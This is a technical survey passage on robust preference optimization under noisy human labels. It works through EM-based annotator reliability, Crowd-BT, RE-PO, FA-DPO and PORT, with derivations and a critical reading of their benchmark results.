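The approach goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their problem came from medicine, where observers enter facts in a patient's record, sometimes wrongly, and nobody has the true answers to check them against. With the true answers, one could count each observer's mistakes. With the error rates, one could work out the most likely answers. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess at one of the two and alternates:

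1. Guess the true answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each observer's error rate by comparing their entries with the guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more say to observers with low error rates, and return to step 2.

Suppose that observer A errs 5% of the time and observers B and C each err 40% of the time. If A records "yes" and the other two record "no", the majority answer is "no". But if both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds of "yes" to "no" are 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, so "yes" is 89% likely. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure" because no round makes the observed data less probable. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) gives a similar intuitive account and adds that the problem remains hard because no true labels exist.

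EM in this form relies on several people labelling the same item. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, point out that with one label per item, the majority vote is just that label, so EM estimates every worker's accuracy as perfect. They instead use a trained classifier's predictions as the provisional truth. A careful worker will agree with the classifier more often than a careless one if each labels enough items and the classifier hasn't memorized their mistakes.

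### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought annotator reliability to comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives every object a score and every annotator a reliability. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded preference, an annotator with reliability r records it with probability

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

The first term covers a correct label and the second a mistaken one. For an annotator with r = 1, the expression reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At r = 0.5, it equals 0.5 whatever the scores are, so the labels of someone who answers at random have no effect on the ranking. At r = 0, the annotator always gives the wrong answer, and each of their labels counts as evidence for the opposite preference.

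Chen and colleagues fit the scores and the reliabilities in turn. Because the problem can have several local optima, they advise starting every annotator at r = 1 and fitting the scores first, as long as most annotators are better than random. RE-PO keeps their formula for the observed labels and replaces the object scores with the language model's margins. (Both papers write the reliability as η, which stands for the clean preference probability here.)

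### A weight for each label

RE-PO's weight w is the probability that a label is correct, given the annotator's reliability and the model's current view of the pair. By Bayes' rule,

w = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

Dividing w by 1 − w gives odds of p/(1 − p) times r/(1 − r). The logarithm of the first factor is the observed margin m, so

w = sigmoid(m + logit(r))

This is the formula from PACMR-DPO's analysis, with logit(r) as the offset. For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, logit(r) is 1.39. A label from this annotator gets a weight of 0.97 if the model's margin in its favor is 2, and 0.35 if the margin is −2. At a margin of 0, the model favors neither response, so the weight is the annotator's own reliability, 0.80. The label is more likely wrong than right when the margin is below −1.39.

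Plain DPO is the case r = 1, where logit(r) is infinite and every weight is 1 no matter how strongly the model disagrees.

### The two-sided loss

For each pair, RE-PO adds the loss for the recorded label to the loss for its reverse, weighted by w and 1 − w:

loss = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

Conservative DPO has the same form but uses the same weights for every pair. RE-PO treats w as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient weight is w − p. The table compares this weight with DPO's for r = 0.8.

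| Observed margin | Model's probability p | Weight w | Gradient weight, DPO | Gradient weight, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

DPO makes its largest updates on the labels that the model most strongly contradicts, while RE-PO nearly ignores them. RE-PO's update still favours the recorded response whenever r exceeds 0.5, because adding a positive logit(r) to the margin raises the probability and so makes w larger than p. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' claim that for a noisy label, where w approaches 0, the second term of the loss flips the direction of the update towards the true preference. RE-PO can almost remove the influence of a wrong label, but the correction has to come from right labels on similar pairs.

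Adding the second term to the loss scales the gradient by (2r − 1)/r. With a single annotator, this amounts to a change of learning rate. With several, it reduces the influence of the less reliable ones, as the factor falls from 0.95 at r = 0.95 to 0.33 at r = 0.6 and zero at r = 0.5.

### If the reliability is known

With r fixed at its true value, each RE-PO update follows the gradient of the exact loss for noisy data, so training ends at the clean optimum. In the running example (η = 0.9, ε = 0.2), at a margin of 2.20, each of the 74 labels for a has a gradient weight of 0.073 and each of the 26 labels for b has 0.208, so the two sides balance at a total of 5.4 each.

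Fixing r at the wrong value leads to the same wrong margins as in robust DPO. But the exact loss on a label can't fall below −log r, which is 0.22 at r = 0.8, and the gradient approaches zero as the margin grows in either direction. RE-PO therefore avoids the persistent gradient that makes memorized labels dangerous in robust DPO.

### Updating the reliability

RE-PO is meant for developers who don't know r. After each round, EM sets each annotator's reliability to the average weight of their labels. An annotator whose three labels have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 would get a new reliability of 0.7.

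Recalculating this average over the whole dataset after each model update would be expensive, so Cao and colleagues use a running average:

new r = (1 − α) × old r + α × (average w of the annotator's labels in this batch)

RE-PO uses α = 0.1, so the estimate depends mostly on the last ten or twenty batches in which the annotator appears. The method doesn't work if r starts at either end of its permitted range, 0.5 or 1. If r starts at 1, as Crowd-BT advises, every weight is 1 and so is their average, so r never changes and RE-PO remains equivalent to plain DPO. If r starts at 0.5, w equals p on every label, so all gradient weights are zero and the model learns nothing.

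### What the convergence theorem assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that repeating the reliability update leads to the true r. They assume that the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, that the update is averaged over the annotator's whole data distribution, and that the model's probability differs from 0.5 on at least some pairs.

The proof has two steps. At the true reliability, the average probability that a label is correct equals the share of labels that are correct, so the update leaves r unchanged. With the model held fixed, the log-likelihood is strictly concave in r, so the update leaves no other value of r unchanged. In the running example, with the model held at η = 0.9 and a starting value of 0.9, r moves to 0.86, then 0.83, then 0.82, and converges to the true value of 0.80.

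The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the model already matches the true preferences, which leaves r as the only unknown. If η = 0.9 and 74% of the labels favour a, for example, q = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)η gives r = 0.8 directly. RE-PO estimates r in order to learn the preferences, and a model that already matches them needs no further preference training. The theorem doesn't show that RE-PO can learn r and the preferences together.

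With a single annotator and margins that can take any value, the labels alone can't separate disagreement from error. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) make the same point for image labels in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*. The preferences and reliability that EM estimates depend on where it starts. The next table shows each step of EM on the running example, where the true reliability is 0.8 and the true preference for a is 0.9. All margins start at 0, and each step fits the model completely before the next begins.

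| Starting reliability | Final reliability | Final preference for a | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, held fixed | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.8, then updated | 0.88 | 0.82 | 1.51 |
| 0.9, then updated | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 1.05 |

Every row fits the labels equally well, since each predicts that 74% of them favour a. EM moves away from the true reliability even when it starts there. While the margins are still too small, the model underpredicts how often annotators agree, and EM partly compensates by raising its estimate of the annotator's reliability. The result is still better than plain DPO, but it recovers less than half of the lost margin in both rows where r changes.

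Tanno and colleagues restore a unique answer by adding a penalty that favours the least reliable annotators who could have produced the labels. Their proof requires that annotators are right more often than wrong on average and that every image has a definite true class. With preference labels, the same penalty would attribute as much disagreement as possible to error. On the running example, it would give r = 0.74 and a unanimous preference for a. On a dataset with many kinds of pairs, the most one-sided pairs would determine the estimated reliability, so the method would need some pairs with a unanimous preference, as Liu and Tao's estimate of the flip rate does.

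### A strong model still starts at zero

In DPO, the margin starts at 0 on every pair, no matter how good the initial model is. Cao and colleagues answer doubts about calibration by saying that training begins from strong initial models. An instruction-tuned model may indeed be good at distinguishing the better of two answers, but the starting margin doesn't reflect that ability.

Cao and colleagues say the early probabilities are close to 0.5, but attribute this to a model that is "not yet well-optimized". With p = 0.5, every weight equals r, and so does their average, so the reliability update leaves r at the value the developer chose. The theorem explicitly excludes this case.

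A strong model can still help later by generalizing better from a few labels to similar pairs. But its margins then come from the noisy labels, so they can't provide an independent check on those labels. RE-PO's weight uses no information from before preference training, unlike Li and colleagues' perplexity difference.

Earlier work on annotators avoided the starting problem by training the classifier first. Khetan and colleagues fit theirs to the majority vote before they rate any worker. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) pre-trains both the classifier and the reliability estimator on labels from a simpler method, and reports better results when the starting point is better. RE-PO could similarly hold r fixed until the margins have spread out. The update would then have different margins for different examples, but this wouldn't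 show how much of the disagreement is error.

### What several annotators add

It helps to know which annotator gave each label. Suppose that on the same kind of pair, 74% of Ana's labels favour a, but only 62% of Ben's do. If η is 0.9, Ana's reliability is 0.80 and Ben's is 0.65. If η is 0.74, Ana's reliability is 1 and Ben's is 0.75. Both explanations fit the percentages, and in both, Ben's labels carry half as much signal as Ana's, measured by 2r − 1 (0.3 against 0.6, or 0.5 against 1). Comparing annotators is therefore enough to rank them and give Ana's labels more weight, even if it can't show whether Ana makes mistakes.

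Preference pairs often have no single true answer, unlike the patient records in Dawid and Skene's work, so repeated labels on the same pair settle less. RE-PO assumes that all annotators share one preference distribution and measures reliability against it. Someone who consistently and sincerely prefers short answers in a pool that prefers long ones will look unreliable. If such an annotator disagrees with the model on most pairs, the update can push r below 0.5. The gradient weight then turns negative, and RE-PO treats the annotator's labels as evidence for the opposite choices. Crowd-BT was designed to treat malicious annotators this way, but neither method can distinguish them from sincere annotators with minority tastes.

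*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, starts from the related criticism that DPO treats pairs on which annotators disagree exactly like pairs on which they are unanimous.

### Using RE-PO with other losses

Cao and colleagues also apply RE-PO to IPO, SimPO and CPO. SimPO scores responses by their average log-probability per token, and CPO adds a term that makes the chosen response more likely. Neither uses a reference model. To get the probability p that the weight requires, they compare a method's loss for the recorded label with its loss for the reverse:

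p = sigmoid(loss for the reversed label − loss for the recorded label)

For DPO, this returns sigmoid(m), so nothing changes, but IPO becomes a different loss. IPO's original loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the DPO margin before multiplication by β. It penalizes a margin for being too large as well as too small. Flipping the label increases this loss by 2h/β, so p = sigmoid(2h/β), and RE-PO trains on −log p and −log(1 − p). Taken as written, the robust version of IPO is a weighted DPO loss with β replaced by 2/β, and it no longer has IPO's target for the margin. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting objective can differ from the original for losses that aren't likelihoods.

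For CPO, the same calculation makes p the sigmoid of 1 + β times the difference in total log-probability between the two responses. Over a few hundred tokens, that difference can easily reach tens of units in either direction, and longer responses usually have lower totals. So p can be near 0 or 1 before training starts, more because of length than quality. Unlike in DPO, the initial model's probabilities affect the weight, but they are a poor guide to which label is right.

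### Results on AlpacaEval 2

In the main experiments, the researchers trained two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (2023) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024), for one epoch each on responses to prompts from UltraFeedback. They added no flips, so the results concern any errors the labels already contained. The datasets don't identify annotators, so the researchers treated all labels as coming from a single "virtual annotator" with a starting reliability of 0.9.

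As Cao and colleagues note, a pool of annotators with different reliabilities has the same overall error rate as one annotator with the average reliability. But using only the average discards information about which annotators are more reliable. If half the labels come from an annotator with r = 0.95 and half from one with r = 0.65, every label gets a weight of 0.80 at a margin of 0.

The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against a fixed set of reference answers. The win rates are adjusted for length because language-model judges tend to favour longer answers.

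| Loss | Mistral, standard | Mistral, with RE-PO | Llama, standard | Llama, with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 21.1% | – | 29.7% | – |
| DPO | 28.5% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% |

RE-PO improves the score in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 7.0 points with the length adjustment and by 1.4 to 7.0 points without it. An earlier version of the paper, which called the method RPO, reports gains of 0.5 to 5.4 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions. The consistency is encouraging, but individual gains are less certain. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The gains in the IPO rows may also come as much from the change of loss as from the weights.

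RE-PO increased training time by about 11% on average across the eight configurations, although the increase was 32 to 40% with SimPO.

### Sensitivity to the starting reliability

Cao and colleagues lead their abstract with the gain of 7.0 points for DPO on Mistral. They varied the starting reliability and α for this combination and scored the variants on the same benchmark. Plain DPO scored 28.5% with the length adjustment and 28.6% without it.

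| Starting reliability | α | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 35.5% | 33.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 30.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 30.9% | 27.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 30.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 33.4% | 34.8% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 31.1% | 28.9% |

The chosen setting, 0.9, has the highest length-adjusted score of the eight. The other seven average 31.3%, which is 2.8 points above plain DPO, and that gain is probably closer to what a developer could expect without tuning on the benchmark. The peak at 0.9 looks at least partly like luck in a single run. Cao and colleagues explain it as a balance between trusting the labels too much and too little, but in that case the scores should rise and fall gradually. The scores at 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 are almost identical, and the raw win rate is highest at 0.75.

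It is also unclear how much the reliability changed during these runs. According to the earlier version, the update took place after the training epoch was complete. With only one epoch, r would then have stayed at 0.9 throughout, and α couldn't have affected the results. But the results in the table differ greatly between values of α, so the updates most likely took place after each batch, as the published algorithm specifies.

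### The run with 227 annotators

MultiPref, a dataset that records who gave each label, is a better test of the method's central idea. Cao and colleagues trained both models on it with a separate reliability for each of its 227 annotators. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 32.9% for Mistral and from 36.3% to 40.4% for Llama. Part of the gain could come from the shape of the weight alone, so the natural control would be to give all annotators one shared reliability.

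The estimated reliabilities cluster near 1, with a tail of annotators with much lower estimates. Cao and colleagues found this tail at every starting value they tried, from 0.80 to 0.99, and take it as evidence that RE-PO identifies noisy annotators. Some annotators in the tail probably are careless, but others may have unusual but sincere tastes. A few recent disagreements could also put a careful annotator there if these runs, too, used batches of 64 pairs. Most annotators would then be absent from any given batch, and those present would usually have a single label in it. With α = 0.1, one label with a weight of 0.35 lowers a reliability of 0.9 to about 0.85.

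As the starting value rises, the main cluster moves closer to 1 and becomes narrower. RE-PO's update contains no prior, although Cao and colleagues describe the starting value as a prior belief, which would explain the shift. The update uses the starting value once and then replaces it step by step, so if the labels determined the reliabilities, enough updates would erase its effect. The shift is what one would expect if the data mainly determine how annotators compare with each other, while the developer's choice of starting value sets their overall level. Annotators with few labels would add to the shift, since their estimates have little time to move.

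### Recovering injected noise

To check the theorem, Cao and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on copies of UltraFeedback with controlled amounts of added noise. They defined an annotator's true reliability as how often the annotator's labels agreed with GPT-4o's. With one annotator, the estimated reliability closely followed the true value as noise increased. With two annotators, only one of whom had added noise, the estimate for the noisy annotator fell with the true value, while the estimate for the other stayed steady.

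This is the best evidence that the update can work in practice, since the model had to learn from the noisy labels and didn't start out calibrated. The result is still consistent with the algebra, because the setup makes the error rate easier to recover. A single model supplied the reference labels, so each pair has one right answer and all disagreement counts as error. Where the better response is easy to recognize, a trained model becomes confident, and the share of labels that contradict it indicates the error rate. On pairs where people split 60 to 40, that share would also include sincere minority votes.

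Cao and colleagues also show two labels to which RE-PO gave very low weights, 0.037 and 0.011. In both, the chosen response gives a plausible answer and then continues with many invented questions and answers, while the rejected response gives a short answer and stops. The labels do look wrong. If the reliability r was still near 0.9, a weight of 0.037 corresponds to a margin of about −5.5. These runs used β = 0.01, so the difference in log-probability ratios was about 550, which can build up only over many tokens. At this β, RE-PO can give labels on very long responses a weight near 0, but on short responses the margin stays near 0 and the weight stays near r, whether the label is right or wrong.

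## Flip rates that differ from pair to pair: FA-DPO

RE-PO gives all of an annotator's labels the same reliability, whether the annotator compared two one-line replies or two long legal analyses. FA-DPO (Flipping-Aware DPO) instead predicts a flip probability for each pair from the responses. If the predictions are right, the correction is exact for every pair. But a sufficiently flexible model of errors can classify any label that the language model fits poorly as a mistake, and the labels alone aren't enough to detect the misclassification.

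### Where errors cluster

Close comparisons are harder to judge. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people repeated 75 judgments after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response again on 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If each person has a settled preference and errs independently each time, these figures imply flip rates of about 15% and 29%. The sample is small, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

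Different annotators also agree less on close pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an earlier summarization dataset in which agreement was about 65% on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. This is weaker evidence of error, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts a nearly even split between two similar responses even without labeling errors. Lower agreement may therefore reflect a clean preference η closer to 0.5 rather than a higher flip rate ε. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates errors that become more likely as the options become more similar, which it describes as more realistic than uniform flips.

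The evidence on length is weaker. *ResponseRank* (2025) found a median correlation of only −0.07 between text length and annotator consensus.

Flips do the least damage on the closest pairs, because when people split evenly, flips in the two directions balance out. A separate flip rate matters most for pairs with a strong preference that labelers can easily miss, such as two long technical answers, one of which contains a subtle error.

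### One average rate for two kinds of pair

Suppose that half the pairs have a flip rate of 5% and half have a rate of 35%. The developer applies robust DPO with the true average, 20%. For a true rate ε and an assumed rate e, the target for sigmoid(u) is

0.5 + [(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2e)] · (η − 0.5)

The correction multiplies the distance between η and 0.5 by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in the cleaner group and by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 in the noisier one, when it should restore that distance. The table lists the resulting margins.

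| Clean preference η | Clean margin | Plain DPO, 5% group | Plain DPO, 35% group | Corrected at 20%, 5% group | Corrected at 20%, 35% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 0.49 | infinite | 0.85 |

At η = 0.75, the correction increases the error in the cleaner group from 0.13 to 0.85. It helps the noisier group but still leaves those pairs with less than half the correct margin. Equally strong preferences in the two groups get margins that differ by a factor of nearly four. The target is still correct on average over both groups, so checking the overall preference rate would not reveal the problem.

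### Two stages and six features

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) divides annotation into two stages. The annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model. An outside influence, such as distraction or deliberate tampering, then flips the label with probability ε(z), which depends on the pair z.

A logistic regression predicts this probability:

ε(z) = sigmoid(ω · h(z) + ω0)

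Here h(z) is a list of six features, and training sets their coefficients ω and the constant ω0.

| Source of the features | Two numbers for each pair | Why they might predict errors |
|---|---|---|
| Length | average length, difference in length | long responses demand more of the annotator |
| Perplexity | average log-probability, difference in log-probability | improbable text is often hard to understand |
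| Implicit reward | average reward, size of the margin | a small margin means the model barely separates the responses |

Xu and colleagues compute the perplexity features from the log-probability of the whole response, without dividing by the number of tokens, so these features overlap heavily with response length.

All the differences are absolute values, so the features stay the same when the two responses swap places. The flip rate is therefore the same whichever response is better. FA-DPO can model labeling errors that are more frequent when the lengths differ greatly, but not a tendency to choose the longer response by mistake.

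### The corrected loss and its gradient

With p as the model's probability for the recorded label, the FA-DPO loss is

loss = −log[(1 − ε(z))p + ε(z)(1 − p)]

FA-DPO uses the exact loss for noisy data, with a separate flip rate for each pair. If the predicted rates are correct, training ends at the same margin as training on clean labels. In the example with η = 0.75, both groups reach a margin of 1.10.

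The gradient weight has the same form as for a single flip rate. To derive it, write the loss as −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)p]. The derivative of p with respect to the observed margin m is p(1 − p), so the derivative of the loss is

−(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)p]

Dropping the minus sign gives the gradient weight:

(1 − p) · (1 − 2ε)p / [ε + (1 − 2ε)p]

At ε = 0, the fraction becomes p/p = 1 and the weight is DPO's 1 − p. At ε = 0.5, the weight is zero. Above 0.5 it turns negative, and the update favours the rejected response.

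| Predicted flip probability | Model contradicts the label, p = 0.1 | Model is undecided, p = 0.5 | Model supports the label, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.21 |

Even a predicted flip probability of 5% removes more than a third of the weight on a label that the model strongly contradicts, but it hardly affects a label that the model supports. When ε is below one half, the fraction increases with the model's confidence, but the whole weight is highest at intermediate values of p. Xu and colleagues say that the weight increases with confidence, which is true only of the fraction.

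### Training two models in turn

FA-DPO trains for a single epoch:

1. Warm up the language model with plain DPO on the noisy labels.
2. Draw a batch, hold the language model fixed and train the flip model on the corrected loss.
3. Hold the flip model fixed and train the language model on the same loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new batches.

The warm-up is necessary because the slope of the loss with respect to ε is −(1 − 2p)/[ε + (1 − 2ε)p]. Before training, p is 0.5 on every pair, so the slope is zero and the flip model can't learn. Later, a label pushes the predicted flip probability up if the language model contradicts it (p < 0.5) and down if the language model supports it (p > 0.5).

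Xu and colleagues prove that the language model reaches the clean optimum if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the flip model converges quickly if the language model's preference probabilities are correct. Each result assumes that the other model is already correct, which leaves the same gap as RE-PO's theorem. The second result also requires that no preference is close to an even split, that no feature is a linear combination of the others, and that the flip model starts near the right answer.

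### The experiments with FA-DPO

Xu and colleagues ran experiments on two datasets, UltraFeedback and Golden HH. They removed UltraFeedback pairs with nearly equal scores before adding noise, which left about 42,400 training pairs. Golden HH had about 42,500. They trained Pythia-1B on both datasets at five noise levels, and Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback at two.

To inject noise, they started with a random logistic model of the same form as FA-DPO's. They adjusted it until the desired share of pairs had a flip probability of at least 0.8, then flipped exactly those pairs.

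The tables show results for Pythia-1B. The first number is accuracy on clean test pairs. The second is the win rate against the model before preference training, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, with ties counting as half a win. ROPO is Liang and colleagues' method.

| UltraFeedback | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2%, 67.0% | 58.6%, 56.4% | 51.9%, 64.4% |
| SimPO | 63.6%, 62.6% | 57.8%, 56.5% | 51.8%, 55.8% |
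| ROPO | 70.8%, 66.8% | 58.9%, 65.6% | 54.1%, 67.3% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2%, 66.7% | 59.0%, 66.1% | 53.9%, 67.1% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1%, 65.6% | 61.7%, 54.9% | 47.7%, 57.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1%, 66.9% | 69.8%, 66.9% | 70.8%, 69.8% |

| Golden HH | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9%, 87.0% | 83.5%, 30.0% | 58.6%, 26.9% |
| SimPO | 98.3%, 65.1% | 82.8%, 24.9% | 60.9%, 27.5% |
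| ROPO | 98.8%, 70.5% | 82.9%, 54.3% | 62.0%, 49.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 99.2%, 88.4% | 82.5%, 62.3% | 60.9%, 49.1% |
| Robust DPO | 96.8%, 77.3% | 87.8%, 53.6% | 56.8%, 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | 99.6%, 88.7% | 98.1%, 82.9% | 98.8%, 78.6% |

With added flips, FA-DPO is far more accurate than the baselines, and on Golden HH it also has a much higher win rate. On UltraFeedback, its win rate is at most 3.3 points above the best baseline's. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

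The larger models show a similar pattern. At 40% flips, FA-DPO raises Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from the best baseline's 66.6% to 78.9%, and its win rate from 56.1% to 68.5%. At 20% flips, its win rate rises by only 0.6 points. Mistral-7B gains 6.6 points in win rate at 20% flips and 14.0 points at 40%.

The warm-up improves accuracy, as the algebra suggests. On Golden HH with 20% flips, accuracy is between 77% and 85% without it and between 97% and 99% with it, depending on how many steps each model trains before switching to the other.

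### How closely the noise matches the method

The injected noise has almost exactly the form that FA-DPO assumes, because in both a weighted sum of the same kinds of features determines which labels are unreliable. To make the test harder, Xu and colleagues gave the flip model only the length features in the runs with added noise. But the conference version of their paper (2026) reports a correlation of 0.935 between predicted and actual flip probabilities, so length alone explained most of the noise.

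FA-DPO assumes random flips, while the experiment flips a pair either always or never. This difference is small for FA-DPO, because a logistic curve with large coefficients can come close to such a step, but it is severe for methods that assume a single flip rate below one half. If length determines the flips, every label on the affected kinds of pairs is wrong, so similar pairs don't provide a majority of correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

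The baselines' accuracy on Golden HH suggests that the models learned the rule behind the flips. With 10, 20, 30 and 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO scores 93.5, 83.5, 73.3 and 58.6%, close to the share of labels left unflipped. A model would get about these scores if it preferred the worse response wherever the rule reversed the label.

Real annotators who tire of long responses would more plausibly guess than choose the worse response every time, and guessing gives an error rate of at most 50%. Length is also a much better predictor in the experiment than it seems to be in practice. The learned flip probability has a 0.95 correlation with average length, whereas *ResponseRank* found almost no relation between length and consensus. The results show that FA-DPO can undo a systematic reversal that its features describe, but they are much weaker evidence that it can correct ordinary human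 mistakes.

The runs without added flips are more relevant to that question, because any label errors in them were already in the data. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's accuracy is 4.8 points higher than DPO's, but the win rates are nearly equal.

### The bias that flips add to the gradient

In their paper on PORT, Zhu and colleagues calculate how pair-dependent flips change the average gradient. Since reversing a label adds the intended label's margin to the DPO loss, a flip probability of ε(z) adds, on average,

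ε(z) × gradient of the margin

to the gradient for that pair. Training moves against the gradient, so this term pushes the margin down. In the two-group example, the added term is seven times as large for a pair in the noisier group as for a similar pair in the cleaner one.

The same calculation gives the bias that remains after correcting at an average rate. Robust DPO with an assumed rate e changes the factor from ε(z) to (ε(z) − e)/(1 − 2e). At e = 0.2, the factor falls from 0.35 to 0.25 in the noisier group and from 0.05 to −0.25 in the cleaner one, an overcorrection as large as the bias remaining in the noisier group.

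PORT uses weights to reduce the bias, but weights also distort the gradient from correct labels. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on each effect and minimize a combination of the two bounds, which yields the exponential weights described earlier. The parameter λ sets the balance. At λ = 0 all weights are equal, and at very large values the method filters out the riskiest positions.

They also give a condition under which a small amount of weighting is guaranteed to reduce the bias. Roughly, the flip rate must exceed the probability the model assigns to the reverse of a correct label. That probability is 0.5 before training, so the condition fails at first for any uniform flip rate below one half. It can hold later, once the model separates most pairs well.

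For pair-dependent noise, Zhu and colleagues sample labels with probability sigmoid(α × reward difference), so errors are more common on close pairs. They conclude that weighting helps whenever α is below 1, which they say happens naturally early in training. But they substitute the model's margin for the true reward difference, which assumes the model has already learned the preferences. The condition also fails here at the start of training, because the flip rate is below 0.5 on every pair with a real difference.

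A simpler remedy for this kind of noise is to multiply β by α. If clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the noise multiplies every optimal margin by α, so scaling β by the same factor would give the same language model as clean training.

### PORT's results

The flip probabilities and gradient norms are unknown in practice, so PORT ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a batch and gives less weight to positions where the rejected token ranks above the chosen one. This rank difference is meant to replace the product of gradient norm and noise, and its correlation with that product is 0.45.

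On AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated human feedback, with 30% uniform flips, Llama-2-7B trained with PORT had a win rate of 67.6% against its starting model. The win rate was 56.8% with DPO and 64.8% with SamS, a method that selects training examples. On Qwen3-4B, SamS did slightly better than PORT, with 53.8% compared with 53.6%. These figures are averages over three seeds.

The next table shows win rates against the starting model on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. It compares uniform and pair-dependent noise, both at the 40% level.

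| Method | Uniform flips | Pair-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 57.6% | 54.8% |
| Robust DPO | 58.4% | 55.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 61.8% | 58.5% |
| PORT | 65.9% | 62.5% |

PORT leads in both columns, and every method except plain DPO does about three points worse under pair-dependent noise. But with only 100 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about five points. PORT also has the highest share of responses that a safety classifier accepts, 49% under pair-dependent noise against 38% for DPO, but a response can pass without being useful. In one example, a user asks how to push their sister into a river, and the classifier accepts the PORT model's rambling about Mother's Day as safe.

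Part of PORT's gain may come from a change in β. With the published settings, its weights range only from 1.11 to 2.02. They multiply the log-probability ratios inside the loss, so they have much the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to between 0.11 and 0.20. Comparing PORT with plain DPO at β = 0.15 would show how much the differences in weight between tokens contribute.

### Explaining labels away

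If a flip model could set ε separately for every label, the FA-DPO loss would be lowest with ε = 0 wherever the language model agrees with the label and ε = 1 wherever it disagrees. On a pair with 74 labels for a and 26 for b, the loss would then approach zero as the margin grew in either direction, even if the language model preferred b and all 74 labels for a were treated as mistakes.

FA-DPO rules out this extreme case because its features give every label on a pair the same flip probability. But it still can't separate disagreement from error, and it can reverse the preference because ε(z) can exceed one half. The 74 to 26 split fits a flip probability of 0.80 if only 10% of people prefer a, and a flip probability of 1 if 26% do.

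The logistic form restricts the choice further by giving similar flip probabilities to pairs with similar features. With so few parameters, the flip model can't single out individual labels, but it can assign high flip probabilities to a whole class of pairs. If annotators apply different standards to long responses, FA-DPO may treat their labels on long pairs as flips and train the language model towards the opposite choices. This depends on how the language model generalizes from short pairs to long ones. Capping ε(z) at 0.5 would prevent the reversal, although the method could still ignore those labels.

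The implicit-reward features weaken the restriction because they make the flip probability depend on margins that the language model is still learning. If 60% of labels on some close pairs favour a, the clean preference for a could be 0.60 with no flips or 0.75 with 30% flips. A flip model that assigns higher flip probabilities to pairs with small margins can push training towards the second explanation, raising the margin from 0.41 to 1.10. Xu and colleagues used these features only in the runs without added noise, where the true flip rates are unknown.

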